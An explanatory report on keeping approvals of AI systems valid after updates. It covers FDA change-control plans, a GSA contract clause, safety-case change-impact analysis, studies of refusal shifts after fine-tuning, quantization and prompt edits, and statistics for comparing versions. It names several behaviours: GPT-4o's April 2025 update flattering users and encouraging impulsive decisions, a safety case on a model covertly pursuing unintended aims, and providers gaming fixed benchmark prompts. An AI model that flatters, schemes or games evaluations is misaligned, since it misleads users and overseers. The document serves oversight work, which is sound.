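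**The modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers where new data will come from, how retraining will work, which results the new version must achieve and how the update will reach users. The manufacturer sets the required results before it sees the test results. A table links each planned change to the tests that apply to it.

**The impact assessment** compares the benefits of the planned changes with their risks and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It covers each change separately, then how one change may affect another and the combined effect of all the changes.

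In an invented example, a company sells software that marks possible hip fractures on adults' X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new makes of X-ray machine. Each new version must be tested on at least 2,000 X-rays from five hospitals that supplied no training data. It must find at least 92% of fractures and clear at least 88% of healthy hips.

| Proposed change | Fractures found | Healthy hips cleared | Outcome |
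|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on images from a new make of machine | 94% | 90% | The company can release it under the plan |
| The same retraining, with a different setting | 97% | 86% | It fails the protocol, so the company can't release it under the plan |
| Extending the software to children | 95% | 91% | The plan doesn't cover children, however good the results |

The company committed to the 88% figure in advance, so that figure applies even though the second version might well be better for patients, since it misses only half as many fractures as the first. A plan would mean little if the manufacturer could change the required figure after seeing the results. For the children's version, the company has to apply the FDA's ordinary test for changes. It would almost certainly need a new submission, because growing bones look different and the FDA has never reviewed that use.

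The plan also has versions, and the guidance has separate recommendations on modifying and maintaining it. If the company wants to lower the 88% figure, it generally needs a new submission, because the FDA authorised the old figure. For each release, the company's records should identify the software version, the test report and the version of the plan that permitted the change. Without the plan version, an inspector couldn't tell which pass mark applied.

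Manufacturers often win FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version updated later under the plan.

Users learn about the plan mainly from the device's labelling, which includes the instructions for use. The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should revise the labelling to describe the change and the new performance. The public summary of the FDA's decision should also outline the planned changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

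Devices also carry a *unique device identifier*. One part identifies the manufacturer and the device's version or model, and the manufacturer has to replace this part when a change creates a new version or model. Another part holds production details, which for stand-alone software include the version number. Software can display the identifier on its start-up screen or in an "About" menu.

Hospital staff can read the version off the screen, but the public can't easily find out which version a given hospital is using. The FDA's public database of identifiers lists device models, not individual installations. A change made under a plan needs no new submission, so it produces no new FDA decision for outsiders to read, and the public summary still describes the device as the FDA originally reviewed it.

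The hospital's vendor could easily write such a plan for a change to its letter assistant's prompt, such as a length limit, and commit to recounting the omissions. Future snapshots are harder to plan for, because the vendor doesn't know what the model provider will release or when. A plan to accept "any later model" would probably be too open for the FDA. A private committee could be more flexible and agree in advance that the vendor may switch to a new snapshot if two doctors find serious errors in no more than 5% of 200 letters. Any other result would go back to the committee. This works only if the vendor can test the snapshot before the alias moves to it.

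### Buying someone else's model

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has tried to secure that opportunity by contract. Its clause on AI systems took effect on 19 October 2026 and included some of the changes that industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA adopted the clause as a departure from its existing regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

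Before a contractor replaces or discontinues a model, it must use "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the successor alongside the old model for at least 30 calendar days for a major version, or 15 for a minor one (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). As Zava warns, "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The minimum periods haven't changed since the June draft, which the law firm PilieroMazza described as far less burdensome than the version before it.

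The contractor must also report any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the system less accurate or truthful. The report comes after the change, within seven calendar days of the contractor identifying it, and must describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and the harm found. The June draft had also required 30 days' advance notice of planned material changes, according to the law firm Venable (2026), but neither Will nor Zava mentions such a duty in the final clause.

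Under a contract with the same terms, the hospital would have had 15 to 30 days to try the new snapshot in June. That is enough if the test is ready, since the March trial and approval together took nine days. The July prompt change would probably not have produced a notice, because the vendor saw shorter letters as an improvement. A stricter filter in August would not have produced one either, unless someone had noticed that it was cutting drafts. The duty to report depends on the supplier recognising the harm, which the customer is often better placed to find.

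The clause partly addresses this by letting the agency run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. It can also suspend use at any time. Will notes that in the June draft, suspension lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a supplier can't use its standard conditions to take these rights away.

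The clause allows for the fact that contractors often depend on another company's model and can't control its retirement. In that case, a contractor must pass on the provider's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to arrange access to the successor once it becomes available. The buyer also needs its own tests. Without them, the evaluation window is "just a countdown", as Zava puts it. Those tests should not depend on a supplier's product. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day that Anthropic was due to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A customer who had built its tests in OpenAI's tools would have had to rebuild them before judging a replacement for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

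A private hospital lacks GSA's bargaining power, but it can reasonably ask for 15 days of parallel access, and a vendor's refusal would be useful information for the committee.

Universities have an even better reason to re-approve an updated product when it marks students' work. Suppose a university approves a marking tool after comparing its marks with those of two lecturers. The vendor updates the model halfway through the summer exams, and the new version is about three marks stricter. Students on the same course have now been marked to different standards, and some near a grade boundary will get a lower grade because of when the tool marked their essay. This can happen even if the new version agrees with lecturers just as well on average across all the vendor's customers. The university awards the grades and hears the appeals, so it has to decide for itself whether to approve the new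 version.

The main objection to requiring new approvals is cost, since few departments can repeat a full trial for every update. A department can reduce that cost by keeping 100 essays that lecturers have already marked, running each new version on them, and asking for a fuller review only if the marks shift. It can also refuse all updates during an exam period if the vendor lets it stay on a fixed version.

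EU law would cover only part of this. A system intended to evaluate students' learning is high-risk, so its provider would have to assess it again after a substantial modification. CERRE describes a less clear case, in which lecturers use a general assistant to write model answers and then mark by hand. The assistant affects the marks, but there is no initial assessment to compare a change against.

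### Three triggers with different consequences

Most of these rules set a single threshold for how big a change must be, with one main consequence for crossing it. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own duty. They designed these triggers for providers of hosted models, who control what customers receive.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
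| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the model again in full, and possibly reconsider who counts as its provider under EU law |
| Drift | A measurable change in replies to a large, fixed set of prompts, such as more answers in the wrong format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, tools, inference budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) | Log the change and disclose it within a fixed period |

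Under this scheme, the hospital would have heard about the August filter whether or not the provider thought it mattered. The June snapshot might have set off the capability trigger, depending on how much the model had improved. The vendor's July prompt edit would also count as a component change if the scheme covered companies that build on hosted models.

The drift trigger covers unintended changes. When a routing fault at Anthropic sent requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, the company could not disclose the change because it didn't know about it. Regularly comparing replies might have revealed the change, although Anthropic's own tests at the time were too noisy to detect it.

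Providers could game any fixed threshold. If they know which prompts a regulator uses, they can keep the answers to those prompts steady while the model's other behaviour changes. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick showed how poorly a measured score can reflect the product people receive. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly and giving qualified outsiders private ones, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. They also leave open which behaviours matter and where the thresholds should lie, the questions providers and regulators would argue about most.

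A threshold can also fail without any cheating. Suppose the hospital requires a new approval whenever an update raises the rate of serious errors by more than one percentage point. Three updates take the rate from 3% to 3.8%, then 4.6%, then 5.4%. No single update raises it by more than one point, but the final rate is above the 5% the committee was willing to accept. The hospital can avoid this by comparing each version with the last approved one instead of with its predecessor. The second update would then have needed a new approval. The FDA's assessment of combined effects and Anthropic's former six-month rule address the same weakness.

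The component trigger requires only a log entry, not a review, so small changes would not swamp reviewers. A large provider may adjust its filters and routing many times a week, and a hospital committee that received every notice would soon stop reading them. With a log, most entries can go unread until letters start to go wrong, when the hospital can look up what changed that week. The committee could also ask to be alerted when the two or three components that most affect its approval change, such as the filter.

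Providers would still face higher costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to change their products quietly. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. UN Regulation 156 sets similar rules for software in cars. Those products usually change less often than a hosted model, so the comparison is a better argument for having such rules than for any particular deadline. A weekly digest of component changes would probably cost a provider little, since the provider needs to record those changes anyway to trace faults. Full re-evaluation is far more expensive, which is a good reason to reserve it for the capability trigger.

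## Whether old evidence still holds after a change

After a change, a reviewer has to decide which earlier results still apply, which tests to rerun, and whether the change creates a risk that no existing test measures. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) sensibly proposes that an update reopens only the steps of the argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions, scoring rules and reference answers often remain valid, while claims about a model's output need new evidence once the model has materially changed. If the supplier won't disclose enough to show what changed, Reynolds would narrow the approval or make it conditional.

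### Tracing a claim to its tests

To apply this rule, a reviewer needs to know which results support which claims. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power record this in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

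Suppose the hospital's safety case claims that the signing doctor receives a complete, correctly addressed draft and will notice most errors in it. The March trial supports this claim, as do four other tests invented for this example. In the table, the August filter is the only change since March.

| Evidence from March | What it depended on | After the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model listed every drug in 495 of 500 drafts | Weights, precision, prompt, serving software | Still applies |
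| Address lookup found the right family doctor in all 100 cases | Tool definitions, serving software | Still applies |
| Filter blocked none of 300 stored letters about overdoses, injuries or controlled drugs | Filter | Rerun on the same letters |
| Whole assistant made serious errors in 6 of 200 letters | Every component | Rerun |
| Doctors noticed 18 of 20 errors planted in drafts | The kinds of error that drafts contain | Decide after the trial |

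This sorting is called *change-impact analysis*, and software can do part of it. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed attaching an input manifest to each piece of evidence, listing what went into it and in which version. A program then flags any evidence whose manifest contains an outdated version. In their example, engineers simplify the design of a system that estimates a truck's fuel level. The program flags an earlier analysis because it used the old design. With content hashes, the rule for the hospital would be:

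flag the evidence if, for any component it depended on, hash in March ≠ hash now

The new filter has a new hash, so the program flags the filter test and the trial of the whole assistant.

Someone still has to decide what each flag means. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) cites a method that marks each part of a safety case "reuse", "recheck" or "revise". "Revise" matters when a change makes the old test unsuitable. Suppose the March filter blocked whole letters, while the new one deletes single sentences. The new filter could pass the old test because it never blocks a letter, yet still remove the sentence about a patient's overdose. The hospital would then need a new test that compares each draft before and after filtering.

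Evidence can also depend on a component indirectly. The study of planted errors did not use the filter, but if the filter makes omissions more common, doctors may miss more errors, because a missing sentence is harder to notice than a wrong date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024), which concerns automated driving, describes a way to limit retesting. Engineers rerun the directly affected items first, and if the new results match the old, they may not need to rerun the indirectly affected ones. For the hospital, a match would require the same kinds of error as well as the same count of six in 200 letters.

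The method works best when a change affects only one part of the argument. *The missing link* (2021) presents a safety case for the software a car uses to recognise its surroundings. Retraining that software means rechecking its measured error bounds, but the test datasets can be reused. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) similarly search a safety case for evidence invalidated by a change, using a factory vehicle's emergency brake as their example. A language model is harder to divide up, because the same weights produce almost everything it does. After a new snapshot, the hospital could keep only the address lookup, the filter test on stored letters and its test materials.

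The manifests also have to be complete, because no tool could flag a filter that the provider never disclosed. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built their tool.

### Safety cases for models that keep changing

AI developers have started to write safety cases for whole models, but it is less clear how to maintain them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended the format but left the question of when and how to update a case after deployment for further research. Lee and colleagues propose a reusable pattern for systems that keep changing, with claims of the form "no worse than the baseline". Such claims suit updates well as long as the baseline stays fixed.

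A safety case can easily leave unclear which parts of a system it covers. In one such case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument. They praised its clarity but could not tell whether "AI model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around the model. Without a clear definition, nobody can say whether adding a guardrail means the case must be reassessed.

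The reviewers also wanted a justified period of validity and a description of the behaviour that would invalidate the argument. According to Gemini's model card, when a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level too. A safety margin is a reasonable way to carry evidence forward, but it has to be large enough to cover the progress models make between tests. The reviewers note that Google will be working to improve some of the relevant abilities, such as the model's awareness of its situation, because they make the product more useful.

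Developers also need time to react when the evidence stops holding. The argument in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) allows the developer one month, an arbitrary figure, to notice a growing risk and reduce it before it passes the acceptable level.

### How fine-tuning changes refusals

Safety results from before fine-tuning may no longer hold afterwards, even if the change looks harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 more likely to give harmful answers.

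Newer measurements show how much the effect varies. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four open models on harmless data from up to five fields. It measured the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, averaged over seven benchmarks. The table gives the change in this average, in percentage points.

| Model | Refusal rate before | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
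|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less often after fine-tuning. Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but left Llama-3.2-3B refusing only 13.6% of harmful requests, so neither the subject of the training data nor a result from another model reliably predicts how fine-tuning will affect refusals. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

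Results also depend on the benchmark. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of requests on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady while its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. A hospital that reran only the medical questions would have missed the drop in refusals. *SPQR* (2025) likewise found that harmful output can return after harmless fine-tuning while the usual measures of quality hold steady or improve.

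General safety tests can also miss the risk that matters in a particular job. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only four percentage points. But on prompts designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers citing protected characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%, and the refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero. Seth and colleagues call the drop in refusals a collapse, but the original model was already unfit for this use, which a lending-specific test before fine-tuning would have revealed.

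Medical training can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with their general counterparts and found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

A test in one language may be weak evidence of a model's safety in another. Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even in a language missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They then sent it harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to flag unsafe answers. The share flagged in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, with no detectable change in English. The Korean share rose by about as much when they left Korean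 out of the fine-tuning data.

The classifier overstated that rise. Three Korean readers from outside the team, who didn't know which version had written each answer, confirmed an increase, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the one the classifier measured. The classifier's flag rate on Korean answers to harmless requests was also 5.5 points higher for the fine-tuned model, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in style. When an automatic judge reports a large shift, the reviewer should have people read a sample from both versions without knowing which version wrote each answer.

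Even repeating the same training gives different results. Fraser and colleagues trained models several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the random choices made during training. In the most extreme case, a version of Llama-3.2-1B carried out 73% of unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another. So if a vendor retrains its model every month by an approved recipe, the reviewer has to test each new model rather than reuse last month's safety score.

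### How lower precision changes refusals

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits usually does little damage to its general ability, but it can change how often the model refuses requests, so earlier refusal results may not hold for the 4-bit version. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with their 16-bit originals. On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so the lower compliance rate was not a clear improvement.

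Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way in a different test. Kaya supplied the first few words of a harmful reply and checked whether the model would continue it. As scored by an automatic judge, the model continued the reply for 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test. A different 4-bit method, Q4_K_M, did not change the results for Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B, so an approval has to name the method as well as the bit width.

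Averages over several models can hide such shifts. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that models refused an average of 18.6% of safe requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The same can happen within one model. As it writes, a model keeps intermediate results for the text so far in a *cache*, and a host can store the cache in fewer bits without changing the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the effect using 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. These are some of its results for a 4-bit cache.

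| Model | Refused with a 16-bit cache | Refused with a 4-bit cache | Share of earlier refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 73.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 49.7% | 13.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 38.4% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |

Mixtral refused slightly more requests overall, but it complied with 19 of the 120 it had previously refused. If those 19 include the requests that worry the approver most, the higher overall refusal rate is not reassuring. With a 2-bit cache, the damage was obvious, and even Gemma's refusal rate fell to 13.4%.

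Some of these reversals are noise. Kaya included 8-bit copies as a control because their predictions barely differ from the original's. The judged result still changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions, without a significant change in the overall rate. If the old version's output varies between runs, reviewers can do a similar check with little effort by running it twice and counting how many results change.

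Most of these experiments used small open models, which may be more fragile than the large models behind commercial services, so a hospital can't use their figures to predict its own. But the experiments show that the direction of a change is hard to predict, so a reviewer who assumes the old refusal rate still holds after fine-tuning or a change in precision is guessing.

### How prompt edits change refusals

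A stricter system prompt can raise a model's refusal rate without making it any better at recognising harmful requests. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separated these two effects in 13 models. *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve.

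ability to tell them apart: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to refuse: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The study compared eight kinds of prompt. The average *c* was 0.302 for prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.553 for prompts that emphasised answering, and the difference was in the same direction for all 13 models. The kind of prompt accounted for about 29% of the variation in *c* that other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in *d′*. More explicit instructions made models more willing to refuse without reliably improving their judgement.

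For a model with a *d′* of 2.4, those two values of *c* mean that switching to the stricter prompt raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A reviewer who retested only the unsafe requests would see an improvement but miss the additional refusals of safe requests.

In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a new system prompt produced a gain of similar size, cutting a model's average compliance with reworded harmful requests from 25.4% to 19.0%. That figure alone can't show whether the model's judgement improved. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results are also more reliable for open models, which they tested on 850 requests, than for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they tested on only 28 to 30.

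### How many tests a comparison needs

Suppose the hospital reruns the filter test and the new filter again blocks none of the 300 letters. If the true failure rate is *p* and the letters are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The hospital can be 95% confident, then, that the filter blocks no more than about 1% of such letters. At 1%, a hospital that sends 20,000 similar letters a year would still lose 200. After *n* tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

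Comparing two versions takes far more tests when failures are rare. Suppose the approved version fails 0.4% of the time and the reviewer wants to notice if the new one fails 0.8% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of tests per version is:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first number sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rate hasn't risen, and the second sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. With these rates, *n* is about 4,600, so a test of 500 prompts would probably miss the doubling.

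Serious errors are more common in the hospital's letters, which makes an increase easier to detect, but doctors have to check every letter. Detecting a rise from 3% to 5% would take nearly 1,200 letters per version. With 200 letters per version, the hospital has an 80% chance of noticing an increase only if the rate reaches about 9%. A pass mark can also miss an increase. If the committee accepts any version with serious errors in no more than 10 of 200 letters, a version with a true error rate of 6% will pass about one time in three.

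Giving both versions the same prompts makes better use of a limited number of tests, because the reviewer can ignore prompts on which the versions agree. Suppose that on 1,000 shared prompts, the new version fails 12 that the old one passed, and passes 4 that the old one failed. If the update made no difference, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is:

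p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

This is the exact McNemar test, which Kaya and Nikkumbh and colleagues also used. The result misses the usual 5% threshold, but this does not show that the versions are equally safe. The best estimate is that failures rose by 0.8 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a rise of about 1.5 points. If the committee can tolerate a rise of at most one point, it cannot conclude from this test either that the new version is worse or that it is acceptable.

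It is better to put the burden of proof on the update. The committee decides in advance how much worse a new version may be, and approves it only if the plausible range of the difference stays within that margin. Kaya applied a two-sided version of this rule, with a margin of five points in either direction. The margin should depend on the harm, since five points might be tolerable for clumsy wording but not for missing drug warnings.

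Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged system has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A reviewer can require stronger evidence before counting any test as failed, or choose a few decisive tests beforehand and treat failures on the others as leads to follow up.

### Small losses that add up

A margin has the same weakness as the hospital's one-point threshold for re-approval, because small losses add up unless the hospital compares each version with the last approved one. If each version may be half a point worse than its predecessor, ten updates can raise the error rate from 3% to 8%. Comparing with the approved version can detect that total rise with about 250 letters per version, whereas detecting a single rise from 3% to 3.5% takes about 15,500.

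Reviewers should save the approved version's answers as well as its scores, because they sometimes can't run that version again. They also need to watch for changes in the test itself. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for testing models for particular applications, treats scores from before and after an upgrade to the scoring software as not comparable. With saved answers, a reviewer can use the new software to rescore both the approved version and the changed one.

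Saved material can mislead, though, if the old system chose it. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) examines a shortcut in which a new model reads evidence that the old one gathered, instead of gathering its own. This takes much less work than a full rerun, but the result is biased if the new model would have gathered something different. For example, if the hospital's assistant searched patient records, giving a new model the pages the old one found would test the writing but not the search. The vendor could estimate the bias by running the full process on a sample of cases.

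### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, despite extensive testing. OpenAI had already made several major updates to the model under the same name. The April update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why testing did not prevent its release.

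The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users but also covered questions about suicide and health. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and OpenAI gave it to a small number of users to compare it with the existing version. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

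The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the comparison seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers reported that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The favourable user results were weaker evidence than they appeared because the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. People who enjoy being agreed with may reward flattery in both training and testing, so the comparison was poorly suited to catching a fault that this feedback had encouraged. A reviewer tracing the effects of the change would have asked what a model might do to earn more thumbs-up ratings, and added a test of whether it agrees with users when they are wrong.

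OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the evidence is an expert's impression. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even subtle changes. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected little effect, and its release notes had given too little detail.

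## Whether outsiders can trace a published evaluation to the served model

OpenAI's staff could look up which version of GPT-4o they had tested and which one they were serving, but customers had only the release notes. The hospital has the same problem with its letter assistant. To decide which published results still apply, it needs a *chain of custody*, a checkable link from a published evaluation to the version now served. Two studies from 2026 looked for such a link in what AI companies publish, and neither found a complete one.

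### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, scores nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also scores seven hosts, which mostly run other companies' models: Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. It has 29 questions on subjects such as version names, release notes, retirement and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts only.

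One author did all the scoring, using only public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded the passage behind each score. The other checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unknown how often two raters would have agreed. A count of five out of nine could easily be four or six. The zeros are more reliable because each was accepted only after a search for counterexamples.

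| What the Scorecard looked for | Providers that had it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
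| A safety evaluation that names the tested snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
| A public route from an API response to the matching evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but rarely tie those results to a version that a customer can request. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 is the one partial exception.

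The total scores don't reflect this. The providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. OpenAI came first even though its GPT-5 card doesn't name the tested snapshot, because the total also includes points for things like notice periods and response metadata. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four, so neither Replicate's content hashes nor Together AI's disclosure of precision made them stand out.

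The score of zero for tracing a response to its evaluation depends partly on how strictly one reads the question. The Opus 4.7 system card arguably comes close to earning the point, but Abraham and Bucknall withhold it because the model name in an API response is only the provider's assertion. Nothing public confirms that the weights, system prompt and filters match those tested. By that standard, better documents alone could never earn the point, because a provider can name the tested snapshot in one line of a system card but would still need a technical way to prove that it serves that snapshot.

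The zero for usage policies matters less. A usage policy mostly tells customers what they may do, so a single policy for the whole service is reasonable. An auditor could also match a dated policy to a dated snapshot.

### Following GPT-5 from a response to its evaluation

GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample, so Abraham and Bucknall use it as their worked example. Suppose an auditor has a response from GPT-5's API and wants the safety results for the system that generated it.

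The auditor first has to identify the snapshot. If they requested a dated snapshot by name, they know which one OpenAI committed to serving, and at this step they only have to trust OpenAI's label.

Next, the auditor opens the GPT-5 system card, which gives scores for several variants in each category of harmful content. The card doesn't connect those variants to dated snapshots, so the auditor can't tell from the card which snapshot each score belongs to.

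Even if OpenAI added the missing identifier, the auditor would still need to know whether the tests used the same filters and system prompt as the system that wrote the response. OpenAI's usage policies don't help, because they cover the whole service and the auditor can't tell which revision applied to the tested system.

The auditor could instead repeat some of the tests on the dated snapshot and compare the scores with those in the card. But OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its service for competing systems, which may discourage an auditor who also works with a rival developer.

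### Chatbots, APIs and resellers

Seven of the nine providers run a chatbot as well as an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time. A family label such as "GPT-5" in the chatbot's menu doesn't identify the snapshot. Only Mistral includes updates to its chatbot's model in its developer release notes.

This gap affects anyone who uses a chatbot to judge a product built on the API. A member of the hospital's committee might try a few difficult letters in the provider's chatbot and find the output excellent, but the vendor's assistant may use a different snapshot and certainly has a different system prompt. Similarly, if the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a dose, a regulator can't infer that the hospital's assistant would do the same.

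The same model can also behave differently depending on who sells it. Abraham and Bucknall note that Azure OpenAI applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. If the vendor moved from OpenAI's API to Azure, the letters would pass through an additional filter while the underlying model stayed the same. Results from OpenAI's API would not show how often that filter blocks a letter about an overdose.

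### Thirteen providers and four probes

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a similar conclusion with a different sample of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 publicly documented a full chain of custody. In their public documents, they did not consistently identify the tested version, tell customers how to see which version was being served, or explain which changes in behaviour would lead to a new evaluation or narrow the earlier safety claims. That last explanation would be especially useful to the hospital, which otherwise has to guess when a published result stops applying.

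The study also includes four small experiments on live systems.

| Probe | What varied | Why it matters for a published result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety redirection | Some responses steered the user towards something safer without refusing | A test that counts only refusals could misclassify them |
| DeepSeek V3 on different endpoints | Behaviour differed with the service that ran the model | A result from one service may not apply to another |
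| Different languages | Behaviour differed within a single deployment | A result in English may not apply to Korean |
| Repeated prompts over 30 days | Behaviour varied over time, with settings meant to make responses repeatable | A result from the first day may not apply on the last |

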